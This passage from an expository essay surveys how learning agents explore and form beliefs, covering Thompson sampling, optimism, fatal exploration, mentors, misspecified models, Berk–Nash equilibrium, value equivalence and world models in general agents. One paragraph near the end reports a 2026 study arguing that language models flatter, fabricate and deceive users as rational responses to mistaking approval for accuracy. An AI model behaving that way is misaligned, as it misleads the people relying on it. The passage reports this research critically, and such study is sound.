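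A one-day trial may reveal too little if, for example, something happens only after ten days of digging in a row. In the version in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the agent therefore acts on each hypothesis it draws for the period that carries nearly all the weight in its discounted rewards, then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this happens because the true hypothesis keeps a positive probability, so the agent draws it again and again and learns more each time about what the best policy leads to. If a false hypothesis predicts a better outcome, the agent eventually draws that too and finds that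 the prediction is wrong.

The guarantee doesn't cover policies that aren't optimal under any hypothesis. Neither A nor B wants the gold that may be in the river, so panning isn't optimal under any hypothesis they draw. They never pan, and their probabilities of gold stay at 0.9 and 0.1. With Thompson sampling, an agent's goals still determine which experiments it carries out.

Thompson sampling also ignores how much harm an experiment might do. When A gave a 15% probability to a trap at the mine, it stayed on the farm forever. If it used Thompson sampling, it would dig as soon as it drew "rich, with no trap", which has probability 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 on each draw. With a new draw each morning, the chance that it would dig within ten days is over 99%. Digging would teach A about the mine unless there is a trap, which would ruin A.

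### Optimism

An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012), the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which predicts every observation with certainty. It follows the best policy for the hypothesis under which it could earn the most. If an observation contradicts that hypothesis, the agent crosses it off and chooses again.

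The list is finite, so the contradictions eventually stop. From then on, the agent gets exactly the rewards that its current hypothesis predicts. The agent chose the most favourable hypothesis on the list, and the true one is still there, so these rewards are at least as good as the best the real environment offers. The agent is therefore acting optimally, even if its hypothesis is false.

For example, suppose the mine yields ore either every day or never, and panning in the river earns either 0.5 a day or nothing. An optimist starts at the mine. If the optimist finds ore there, it earns 1 a day and never visits the river. It may act forever on a hypothesis that is wrong about the river without losing anything.

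Sunehag and Hutter also prove a limit on the number of days the agent can do badly. With a discount factor of 0.9, its prospects can fall short of the best possible by more than 1% of the maximum on at most about 46 days per hypothesis on the list.

When observations are partly random, they may never contradict a hypothesis, so the agent instead drops any hypothesis that gives the data less than some fraction z of the probability that the best-fitting hypothesis gives them. If z is 0.01, A acts as though the mine is rich until barren days outnumber productive ones by four, because 4⁴ = 256 is the first power of 4 above 100. It abandons only one rich mine in 256, compared with one in four when it had a discount factor of 0.8 and followed its best Bayesian policy. At a poor mine, it takes an average of 6.7 days to give up and loses about 2.7 in total, equivalent to more than four harvests.

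The most favourable hypothesis depends on what the agent wants. An optimist who valued gold most would start at the river and might never learn about the mine. Two optimists with different goals can both end up acting optimally and still disagree about each other's work.

### Agents that seek information

Agents with different goals will learn the same things only if their exploration depends on what they don't know rather than on what they want. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes an extreme case, Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which get their utility from information alone. Such an agent values an action by how much it expects the action to reduce its uncertainty, measured in bits. Uncertainty between two equally likely hypotheses counts as one bit.

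With A's prior, a day of digging gives an expected 0.28 bits of information, a day of panning 0.09 and a day of farming none. Digging is expected to give less information as the agent becomes surer about the mine. If the agent looked only one day ahead, it would dig until the numbers of ore days and barren days differed by two, then try panning the river.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares knowledge-seeking agents with entropy-seeking agents, which prefer observations that are hard to predict, and points out that noise distracts the entropy-seeking ones. An entropy-seeking agent that tosses a coin it knows to be fair gets a full bit of surprise every time but learns nothing. In computable environments without randomness, both kinds of agent eventually do as well as possible by their own measures, but this doesn't guarantee that they will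 get any ore or harvests. Two knowledge-seeking agents also have the same goal, so using them sidesteps the question of whether agents with different goals come to agree.

A more useful design lets an agent keep its own goals and seek information only some of the time. Cohen and colleagues discuss two examples. BayesExp starts a burst of exploration whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Inq explores at random, more often when there is more to learn. A starts with about 1.5 bits of total uncertainty about the mine and the river, so it can't keep expecting large gains forever, and exploration becomes rarer. By the time exploration is rare, these agents have nearly accurate beliefs about what every sequence of actions open to them would do. If A and B both explored like this, they would come to agree about the river as well as the mine.

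Some questions would stay open even with this exploration. *AIXIjs* notes that in the most general classes of environments, there are always hypotheses that an agent can't falsify. For example, an agent that farmed on its first day will never find out whether digging that day would have turned up a diamond.

### Why trying everything is fatal

Cohen and colleagues prove that exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal has a drastic consequence in a dangerous world. Their argument has these premises:

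1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so it can't rule out any of them in advance.
2. The true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent can't get close to the maximum reward forever.
3. Destruction stays within reach. Situations that a program could recognise keep arising in which some fixed plan, lasting a fixed number of steps, would destroy the agent with at least some fixed probability.

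Suppose A has gone down a dangerous shaft nine times and never does so again. Some computable environment matches the real one until the tenth descent, then gives the maximum reward forever. A sees the same things in both environments, so it never makes the tenth descent in either. In the imaginary environment, it always falls short of the best possible value by a substantial amount, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning works for any number of descents and for any other plan, so the agent has to keep trying everything. The possibility of an imaginary reward therefore has the opposite effect to a dogmatic prior, which keeps the agent from exploring because it expects an imaginary punishment.

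If each descent has a 1% chance of killing A, its chance of surviving a thousand descents is about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. So the agent is destroyed with probability one unless the third premise fails and destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of access to destruction "incapacitation", because a real-world agent with no way to destroy itself would have lost most of its abilities. The word fits less well if a flood closes the only dangerous shaft, since A would then be safe and might have lost very little.

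The theorem gives no time limit for any of this. It is striking because asymptotic optimality is a weak standard. An agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as possible from inside the trap, yet even this requires fatal exploration. The conclusion is slightly weaker for agents that are optimal only on average over time, because opportunities for destruction may continue if they become rare enough.

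The natural response is to give up the first premise. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring when the risk is too great. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful. But an agent that stops exploring can keep a false belief that its goals gave it no reason to correct.

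### What a mentor can and cannot teach

They propose an agent called Mentee. Like the earlier agent of Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, it explores by letting a mentor choose its actions some of the time. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's behaviour. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward given its current beliefs. If Mentee's prior gives positive probability to the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and Mentee doesn't have to plan ever further ahead, the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

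Mentee gives up asymptotic optimality, and with it the chance to learn about anything that neither it nor its mentor tries. Its forecasts converge to the truth for the mentor's policy and for its own. If A's mentor farms every day, A will eventually earn at least 0.6 a day, but it may never discover a rich mine. Two agents with different goals and the same mentor will come to agree about what that mentor's policy leads to. If one learns from a farmer and the other from a miner, they may not agree about much. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, so it can still destroy itself when it acts on its own judgement.

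Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid containing rewards and permanent traps. Averaged over 20 runs, it did better than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The other agents had no mentor, so the test is evidence for the value of a well-informed mentor more than for a better way to explore.

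### Who pays for the experiments

If agents share their records, only one of them has to accept the risk or loss of exploring, and each would rather another agent did it. Suppose two agents have A's preferences and a discount factor of 0.8. Digging for a day, then staying only if there was ore, was worth 0.06 more than farming forever. Watching the other agent dig for a day is worth 0.16 more, because it gives the same information without the loss of 0.1.

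Economists call this strategic experimentation. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) uses a model that includes the standard ones of Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris and of Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps. Several players choose between the same safe and risky options and see all the results, so they always share the same beliefs. Each player weighs the expected loss from an experiment against the benefit to itself, whereas a planner who cared about all the players would count the benefit to the whole group. As a result, players experiment too little if they base their choices only on their current shared belief.

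*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) analyses a two-player version that lets us quantify this. Suppose a mine is equally likely to be good or bad. A good mine yields a nugget worth 5 on one day in five, and a bad mine never yields anything. A day's digging means losing a harvest worth 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9 per round, in which each player moves once. An agent digging alone would give up after five failures. Two agents who see each other's results also give up after five failures in total, although seven would be best for the pair. They then agree completely about the mine, but if it is good, there is a 33% chance that they will abandon it, compared with 21% if they gave up only after seven failures.

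Hiding the results increases experimentation. If players can see each other dig but can't see what they find, a player who keeps digging may have found a nugget, which encourages the other to dig too. So a player who has found nothing has a reason to carry on, to get the other to do some of the work. Renault and colleagues show that if neither player randomises, they make at least as many attempts as would be best for the pair, and at most twice as many. In the example, they both give up after between 7 and 14 failures, which lowers the chance of abandoning a good mine to between 21% and 4%. But while they are digging, each knows only its own failures, so their beliefs differ.

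Players who see everything can sometimes prevent free-riding by threatening to stop experimenting if anyone shirks. Hörner and colleagues prove that this threat can produce the ideal amount of experimentation when results arrive partly as a continuous, noisy stream and players can react quickly. The threat fails when a single success proves that the risky option is good, as with the nuggets, because everyone wants to dig after a success and nobody would carry it out.

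### A line of visitors

Free-riding is worst when each agent acts only once, because it gains nothing from what its own action reveals. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) study agents who act one after another, like customers who read online reviews. Each sees every earlier choice and its result, chooses what looks best for itself, and leaves. If all the visitors to the farm and the mine had A's preferences, the first would farm, and so would everyone after, since they would still have no results from the mine.

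The line can also go wrong when both options are uncertain. Suppose a north mine is rich with probability 0.8, yielding ore on 80% of days, and otherwise poor, yielding ore on 20%. A south mine yields ore either every day or never, with equal probability. The first visitor has a 0.68 chance of finding ore in the north and a 0.5 chance in the south, so goes north. Later visitors also go north unless barren days there come to outnumber days with ore. This is certain to happen eventually if the north mine is poor, but has a probability of only 0.25 if it is rich. So the probability that nobody ever tries the south mine is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. In half of those cases, the south mine yields ore every day, and a single visit would have shown it.

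Banihashem and colleagues prove a general bound with a short argument. The expected advantage of the north mine starts at 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Like any Bayesian expectation, it is a martingale, so its average is still 0.18 when somebody first goes south, or at the end of the line if nobody does. The expected advantage is zero or less if somebody goes south and at most 1 otherwise, so the probability that nobody goes south must be at least 0.18. The visitors share all their data and hold identical beliefs throughout, so their agreement is no sign that they have found the better mine.

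Visitors with different goals can prevent this. Suppose every tenth visitor to the farm and the mine has B's preferences. These visitors lose nothing by digging, so they always dig. Their results accumulate in the shared record, and everyone eventually learns which kind of mine it is. A now learns the truth because of the same difference in goals that kept it ignorant when it couldn't see B's records. Banihashem and colleagues cite results in which diversity among agents replaces deliberate exploration, though these results rely on strong assumptions about how one person's reward relates to another's. They also show that a small share of optimists can greatly reduce the losses of the whole line of visitors, even if everyone else is pessimistic.

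Different goals make the problem worse when the agents who could run an experiment don't care about the answer. In the game with the nuggets, each player gets its own share of the benefit. Suppose instead that only a third agent, C, wants gold, and C lives too far away to pan for it. A would lose 0.6 by panning for a day and gain nothing, so A won't do it, however much the result would be worth to C. Unless C can compensate A for the lost harvest, the river stays untested and the disagreement continues.

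## When no available model is true

The agents in the last two sections always had the truth among their hypotheses. A and B thought the mine was either rich or poor, and they were right. If the mine instead yields ore on 60% of days, both hypotheses are false, and the agents have a misspecified model class, meaning a set of hypotheses that does not contain the true one. Misspecification is hard to avoid. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) point out in *Active learning with a misspecified prior* that a prior over a family described by a few numbers, such as all straight-line demand curves, gives probability zero to most of the ways payoffs could depend on actions.

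### Beliefs settle on the closest hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that a Bayesian with a misspecified model class still ends up, under certain conditions, with nearly all its probability on a particular set of hypotheses. When the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution P, these are the hypotheses Q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from P:

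D(P‖Q) = the sum, over observations y, of P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. For a mine that yields ore on 60% of days, the "rich" hypothesis has a divergence of 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105, and the "poor" hypothesis has a divergence of about 0.382.

Under Bayes' rule, each day's result changes the logarithm of the odds on a rich mine, and the average change is the difference between the two divergences, 0.382 − 0.105 = 0.277. In 100 typical days, with 60 of ore and 40 barren, the odds grow by a factor of 4²⁰, which is over a trillion. The agent becomes certain that the mine yields ore on 80% of days, and more data make it more certain. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to model classes too large to describe with a finite list of numbers.

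The agent could have done better with the same two hypotheses by keeping its probability of a rich mine at 2/3. It would then have forecast ore with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is exactly right. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that some non-Bayesian rules can outperform Bayes' rule for this reason. If the agent gives every update the same small weight, its beliefs keep changing but stay near the best mixture of hypotheses most of the time.

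Misspecification usually does not stop agents from agreeing. Two agents with the same data and the same list of hypotheses settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth, whatever their goals and initial weights. The exception is when hypotheses tie for closest. Suppose that the mine has a 50% chance of yielding ore each day, and that one agent starts with probability 0.5 of a rich mine and the other with 0.9. "Rich" and "poor" are then equally far from the truth. The counts of ore days and barren days become equal infinitely often, and each time they do, both agents are back at their priors and forecast ore with probabilities 0.5 and 0.74. These returns become rare, with a chance of only about 0.8% on day 10,000, but they never stop. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't rule this out, because both agents gave probability zero to a long-run ore share of one half.

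Ties are common in models with many parameters, and *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows how Bayes' rule can break them. In one example, a worker gets poor results on two measures and explains them by her ability q and her circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. Her model predicts averages of q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a known constant between 0 and 1. Both true averages are zero, and she can fit them perfectly in two ways. Either q = 0 and c can take any value, or q = c = d, so she is able but her circumstances exactly cancel out her ability.

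After n observations, she can't tell apart values of q and c that differ by less than roughly 1/√n. The values that fit almost perfectly with zero ability form a strip about that wide, and those around q = c = d form a patch about that small in both directions. The strip therefore contains about √n times as much prior probability as the patch, so she comes to blame her ability. This happens with every smooth prior that rules nothing out, so two workers with different priors of this kind reach the same conclusion even though the data alone don't favour it.

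### When the agent's actions decide which model fits best

Berk's agent only watches. If an agent's actions affect what it sees, they also affect which hypothesis comes closest. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, handle this by weighting the divergence for each action by how often the agent takes it:

K(σ, θ) = the sum, over actions x, of σ(x) × D(Q(· | x)‖Q_θ(· | x)).

Here σ(x) is the probability that the agent takes action x, Q(· | x) is the true distribution of what follows, and Q_θ(· | x) is the distribution under hypothesis θ. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a strategy σ that is optimal given some belief that gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ). Their definition also covers games with several players, and they prove that if players' behaviour settles down during learning, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

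The agent's goals determine its strategy, and the strategy determines the weights. One of their examples is a person who pays a progressive tax but believes that it takes a fixed percentage of income. Suppose that the true percentage equals income in thousands, so someone who earns 20,000 pays 20% and someone who earns 50,000 pays 50%. Two workers hold the same mistaken model, but one finds effort four times as unpleasant as the other. If the effort of earning z thousand is as unpleasant as losing kz²/2 thousand, with k = 0.04 for the first worker and 0.01 for the second, then the first has a single equilibrium income of 20,000 and the second has one of 50,000. Because they feel differently about effort, the first is sure that everyone pays 20% and the second that everyone pays 50%. For an income of 50,000, they expect tax bills of 10,000 and 25,000 respectively.

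This resembles incomplete learning with a correct model class, but exploration doesn't fix it. Suppose each worker has to earn the other's income one year in ten. The best-fitting percentages are then about 22% and 48%, since each worker still earns their usual income in the other nine years. Both workers attribute bills that don't fit a fixed percentage to chance, because there is no other explanation within their model.

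An equilibrium may also require the agent to keep switching. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10 and sells an average of 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher. She believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. Only a = 42 and b = 4 would fit both prices, and these values are outside her ranges. If she always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which predicts revenue of 100 at the higher price, from sales of 10, against 68 at the lower, so she should switch. If she always charges 10, every line that fits her sales predicts more revenue at 2. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that both prices bring in about 67 on average, although the higher one brings in only 20.

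### Patience can keep beliefs from settling

Fudenberg and colleagues study how such a seller's beliefs change over time if she values information. Their seller can cut her price, keep it or raise it, and she considers two hypotheses. If demand is insensitive to price, cutting earns −3, keeping earns 0 and raising earns 1. If demand is sensitive, cutting earns 1, keeping earns 0 and raising earns −3. In truth, either change earns −1.3 and keeping the price earns −0.3, with random noise in each case.

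When the noise is normal with variance s², the divergence is the squared gap between the predicted and true averages, divided by 2s². If she raises the price, she earns −1.3 on average. This is closer to the −3 predicted under sensitive demand than to the 1 predicted under insensitive demand, so the evidence favours sensitive demand and she becomes more inclined to cut. If she cuts, the evidence favours insensitive demand. She learns nothing by keeping the price, since both hypotheses predict the same earnings.

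A seller who cares only about current earnings keeps her price whenever she gives each hypothesis a probability of at least 1/4. Her experiments push her beliefs into this range, where she stops changing the price and her beliefs settle. A patient seller keeps experimenting because she thinks that finding out which hypothesis is true would let her earn 1 forever instead of 0. Neither hypothesis is true, so she never finds out, and her probabilities swing back and forth forever. If she weights earnings at time t by e^(−rt), the threshold is a discount rate of r = 6/s², below which her beliefs never settle.

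Patience made A more likely to learn the truth about the mine, but here it makes the seller earn 1 less per unit of time than she would by leaving the price alone. Two sellers who differ only in patience also end up with different beliefs, one fixed and the other always changing. A real seller might notice that she keeps changing her mind and drop the model. Fudenberg and colleagues accept this, but reply that every sequence of earnings is possible under her hypotheses, so Bayes' rule never forces her to reject them. They also show that beliefs settle, whatever the agent's patience, if one of the two hypotheses is closer to the truth for every action. This includes cases where a hypothesis is only slightly wrong about informative actions and exactly right about uninformative ones.

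### Thompson sampling and other recent extensions

Thompson sampling brought agent A back to the mine until it learned the truth. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what it does with two actions and two hypotheses, neither of which need be true. Suppose an agent chooses each day between a north mine and a south mine. One theory puts the average yields at 1 in the north and 0 in the south, and the other reverses them. The results fall into three cases:

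- If the true averages are 0.9 and 0.2, results from both mines favour the first theory, and beliefs converge to it.
- If they are 0.9 and 0.8, each theory gains support from the mine it makes look better. The agent eventually settles on one theory, and early luck affects which.
- If they are 0.2 and 0.3, each theory loses support at the mine it makes look better. The agent goes back and forth forever.

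In the middle case, two agents with the same prior and the same goals can permanently disagree if they don't share records, so different goals don't cause the divergence. The agent that settles on the south mine permanently loses 0.1 a day, and Thompson sampling's exploration fades before it can correct the error. Dai and colleagues find that with many hypotheses and roughly symmetrical errors, beliefs are more likely to concentrate on one or a few hypotheses than to keep moving among all of them.

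Jin shows that an agent's behaviour can cycle endlessly even when its model class contains the truth, but only if its prior gives that truth probability zero. If behaviour does settle, the agent's belief must again favour the explanations that need the fewest and least exact coincidences. This requirement rules out some Berk–Nash equilibria that rest on contrived beliefs about untried actions.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models. They argue that a language model that can't distinguish a user's approval from accuracy may flatter users and take the approval it receives as evidence that it was right. They claim that flattery, fabrication and deception are rational responses to a wrong model of the world, and that experiments on six families of language models support this. Their central theorem assumes a Bayesian learner whose actions become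 optimal given its beliefs, which is a strong idealisation of how developers train language models.

### Two straight lines for one curve

In the cases so far, agents with different goals have ended up with different wrong models because they collected different data. A small example shows what happens if they then share that data.

Suppose the hardness of the ground at depth x is y = x², for depths from 0 to 1. Agent A ploughs, so it needs to know about depths below 0.5, and agent B digs, so it needs to know about depths above 0.5. Each can represent only straight lines, and measures hardness evenly across its own range. The measurement error is normally distributed, so the closest line for each agent is the one with the smallest average squared error over the depths it samples. A arrives at a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.042, and B at a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of −0.542. At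 a depth of 0.9, where the true hardness is 0.81, A forecasts 0.41 and B forecasts 0.81, to two decimal places.

If they pool equal amounts of data, both fit a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.167. They now agree at every depth, but each forecasts worse than before in the range it cares about. This table gives each line's typical error (the square root of its average squared error). In the last two rows, each agent uses all the data but gives measurements from the other's range a tenth of the weight.

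| Data used | Slope | Intercept | Forecast at 0.9 | Typical error below 0.5 | Typical error above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | 0.50 | −0.042 | 0.41 | 0.019 | 0.289 |
| B's own | 1.50 | −0.542 | 0.81 | 0.289 | 0.019 |
| Pooled, equal weights | 1.00 | −0.167 | 0.73 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Pooled, weighted by A | 0.79 | −0.106 | 0.61 | 0.047 | 0.139 |
| Pooled, weighted by B | 1.21 | −0.311 | 0.77 | 0.139 | 0.047 |

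Pooling makes each agent's typical error in its own range four times as large. An agent that must choose among wrong lines may therefore regret having more data, whereas an agent with a true hypothesis on its list never has this reason to. A has reason to give B's measurements little weight, or none if A will never dig deeper than 0.5. B likewise has reason to discount A's measurements, so their forecasts diverge again even though both have the same records.

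### Which premise fails

The merging theorem can still hold when A and B fit only straight lines. Smooth priors over all lines are mutually absolutely continuous, and when A and B condition on the pooled data, they come to agree, though on a line that is wrong.

Weighting breaks a different premise, that both agents condition on the whole common record. An agent that counts a measurement as a tenth of a measurement isn't applying Bayes' rule to what it saw. An ideal Bayesian wouldn't need to weight measurements this way, because it could keep probabilities for every possible curve and compute a separate forecast for each decision. A and B can each keep only one line, so each has to choose where its line will be accurate.

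Limited memory can have a similar effect without deliberate weighting. *Selective-Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) studies agents who remember some experiences more readily than others and update as if the remembered ones were all that happened. If such an agent's behaviour settles, its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit the remembered outcomes. If A remembers every measurement shallower than 0.5 but only a tenth of the deeper ones, it arrives at the weighted line in the table.

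Agents may also simplify the same data differently for reasons other than their goals. *Belief polarization in a complex world* (Haghtalab, Jackson and Procaccia, 2021) models people who face a penalty that rises with the complexity of their beliefs. Even with large samples from the same distribution, these people can disagree substantially because they simplify the world along different dimensions. Such a disagreement comes from their goals only if those goals determine what each person leaves out.

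### Would a richer model class remove the conflict?

One could object that A and B disagree only because they fit straight lines. If both could also use an x² term, the true curve would be the best fit at every depth. With enough data, both would find it whatever positive weights they gave to the measurements, and A could find it from shallow ground alone. Weighting by relevance matters when no available model is right everywhere, because A and B must then trade accuracy at some depths for accuracy at others.

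The conflict can be avoided even if the model class doesn't contain the truth. An agent with room for two lines could use A's line below 0.5 and B's line above it, with a typical error of only 0.019 in both ranges. So the conflict arises only if an agent lacks the capacity to serve both purposes at once.

This is correct, but it doesn't cover weights that depend on the results themselves. An agent that remembers some results more often than others may favor a false hypothesis over a true one. Suppose a mine yields ore on half of all days, and an agent that wants ore remembers every day it found some but only half of the barren days. Two thirds of the days it remembers have ore, so it comes to believe that the mine yields ore on two thirds of all days, even if its hypotheses include every possible rate.

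A richer class can also forecast worse when data are scarce. If each measurement of hardness has a standard error of 0.1 and A has fewer than about 30 of them, a straight line will usually forecast shallow ground better than a curve with an x² term, because the extra term fits some of the noise. This advantage disappears with more measurements. But if the ground has ten layers that behave differently and the agent can use only two lines, it again has to decide which layers matter most to it, however many measurements it has.

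## How much of the world an agent needs to model

When A and B fitted straight lines to curved ground, each gave up accuracy where it didn't need it. An agent can sometimes go further and leave out much of the world without doing any worse at its goal, so agents with different goals have a reason to keep different models. Competence limits how much an agent can leave out, because an agent that can do many things well has to know how the world responds to its actions.

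### A model that is good enough for one goal

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much a model can get wrong without affecting the plans an agent makes with it. In their setting, the world is always in one of several states. A model consists of a reward for each action in each state and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. To plan, an agent repeatedly works out how good a state is from how good the next states are:

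T_π v(s) = the expected value of r(s, a) + γ × v(s′).

Here the policy π chooses action a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the value function v gives each state a value. The rule T_π is called the Bellman operator. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if T_π v is the same under both models for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans with only those policies and functions can make the same plans with either model.

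Suppose a field is either wet or dry each day and a mine shaft is either open or blocked, so there are four states. Each day an agent can either open a sluice or clear the shaft. If it opens the sluice, the field will be wet the next day with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.3. If it clears the shaft, the shaft will be open the next day with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.4. Agent A gets a reward of 1 whenever the field is wet, and agent B gets 1 whenever the shaft is open. A needs to know only 0.9 and 0.3 to see that it should open the sluice every day, and B needs only 0.8 and 0.4 to see that it should always clear the shaft. A complete model would not increase either agent's reward.

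A complete model needs 24 numbers, three for each of the eight combinations of state and action, because the probabilities of the four next states must sum to one. Grimm and colleagues prove a formula showing that a model that only has to get A's values right can vary in 16 of these 24 dimensions. A model that has to get both A's and B's values right can still vary in eight, because neither agent cares how often a wet field and an open shaft coincide. If a third agent gets a reward only when both happen, only the true model works for all three. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) points out that the class of acceptable models grows as an agent considers fewer policies and value functions.

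Agents with limited capacity benefit most from this freedom. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model that best fits the observed transitions may not be value-equivalent to the true environment, even when another model of the same size is. The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) cites their finding that models chosen for value equivalence can outperform conventional ones of equal capacity.

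### Omission and contradiction

A has no forecast for the shaft, and B has none for the field. Their models differ only in what they leave out, so a single model of the whole environment could match every probability in both. If A ever needed to know about the shaft, it could copy B's two numbers without changing anything it already believed.

Value equivalence does not guarantee that the agents' forecasts will be consistent. A could plan just as well with a model in which the shaft is always blocked, but its forecast would then contradict B's. On a day when they clear the shaft, the distance between their forecasts for the next day would be 0.8.

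*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a maze with a reward only at the exit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a room three steps from the exit is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Suppose two doors lead to different rooms, each three steps from the exit. A model that mixes up which door leads to which room still gives both doors their correct value. An agent that uses this model is wrong about which room it would see behind each door, but the error doesn't reduce its reward.

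Some AI training methods permit such errors. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns a model by predicting rewards, values and its own policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this training sets no target for the transition probabilities, so the model can be right about value and wrong about the full distribution of observations. Unlike off-policy errors, these can concern actions the agent regularly takes. An ideal Bayesian would correct them because it conditions on everything it observes, but an agent that checks only its reward forecasts may never do so.

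### What a general agent has to know

The agents so far each had one goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of its environment.

The result assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities. The agent fully observes this environment, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. It follows a deterministic policy for each goal it is given. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the mine, dig and find ore, then dig again and find none", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is now a maximum failure rate. The agent needn't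 be Bayesian or have consistent preferences.

Suppose we want to recover the probability of ore at a rich mine from an agent's choices. We set it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- raise a red flag, then find ore on at most k of ten days of digging
- raise a blue flag, then find ore on more than k of the ten days

The flag shows which option the agent has chosen. If k is 7, the blue option has a 0.68 chance of success, so a perfect agent raises the blue flag. If k is 8, the red option has a 0.62 chance, so it raises the red one. The agent switches at 8, the median number of finds. To estimate the probability, Richens and colleagues subtract one half from the median and divide by the number of days, which gives 7.5/10 = 0.75. With 100 days of digging, the agent switches at 80, and the estimate is 0.795.

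An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point. If δ is 0.5, the agent can't choose an option with less than half the other's chance of success. Over 100 days, it must switch between 78 and 82, so the estimate will be between 0.775 and 0.815.

In general, if p is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each day of digging takes two subgoals and the flag takes one, so 100 days need a depth of 201. For p = 0.8, the bound on the error is then 0.04 for a perfect agent and about 0.13 for an agent with δ = 0.9. With 1,000 days, the bound for the weaker agent also falls to 0.04. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it succeeds at least a tenth as often as the best possible agent on very long tasks. For nearly perfect agents, Richens and colleagues prove that the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

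Rare events are an exception. If an event happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the event's probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

Two agents that meet these conditions must have similar beliefs because both are close to the truth. At depth 201, two perfect agents can differ by at most 0.08 about the chance of ore on a given day. This is weaker than merging, because small differences about each day can still add up to completely different forecasts of the whole future, as they did for the two people who were sure of slightly different coins.

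### Why one-step goals reveal so little

At depth 1 the bound divides by zero, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give a useful bound there. An agent that has to reach its goal in a single step only needs to know which action gives it the best chance. If we ask it to find ore tomorrow, it goes to the mine where ore is more likely, whether the chances are 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.02 and 0.01. From its choice we learn which chance is larger, but not how large either one is. The proof considers a case where every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value for any of the probabilities.

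Longer goals reveal the sizes of probabilities because the agent has to compare totals. For example, to choose between "at most 7 finds" and "more than 7", it has to distinguish a mine that yields ore on 80% of days from one that yields it on 60%.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps taken at random, then tried to recover the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about how accurate the recovered probabilities would be. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was still only 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. But these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned, so the experiment is evidence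 that the method can recover a model from behaviour, not that agents built without a model acquire one.

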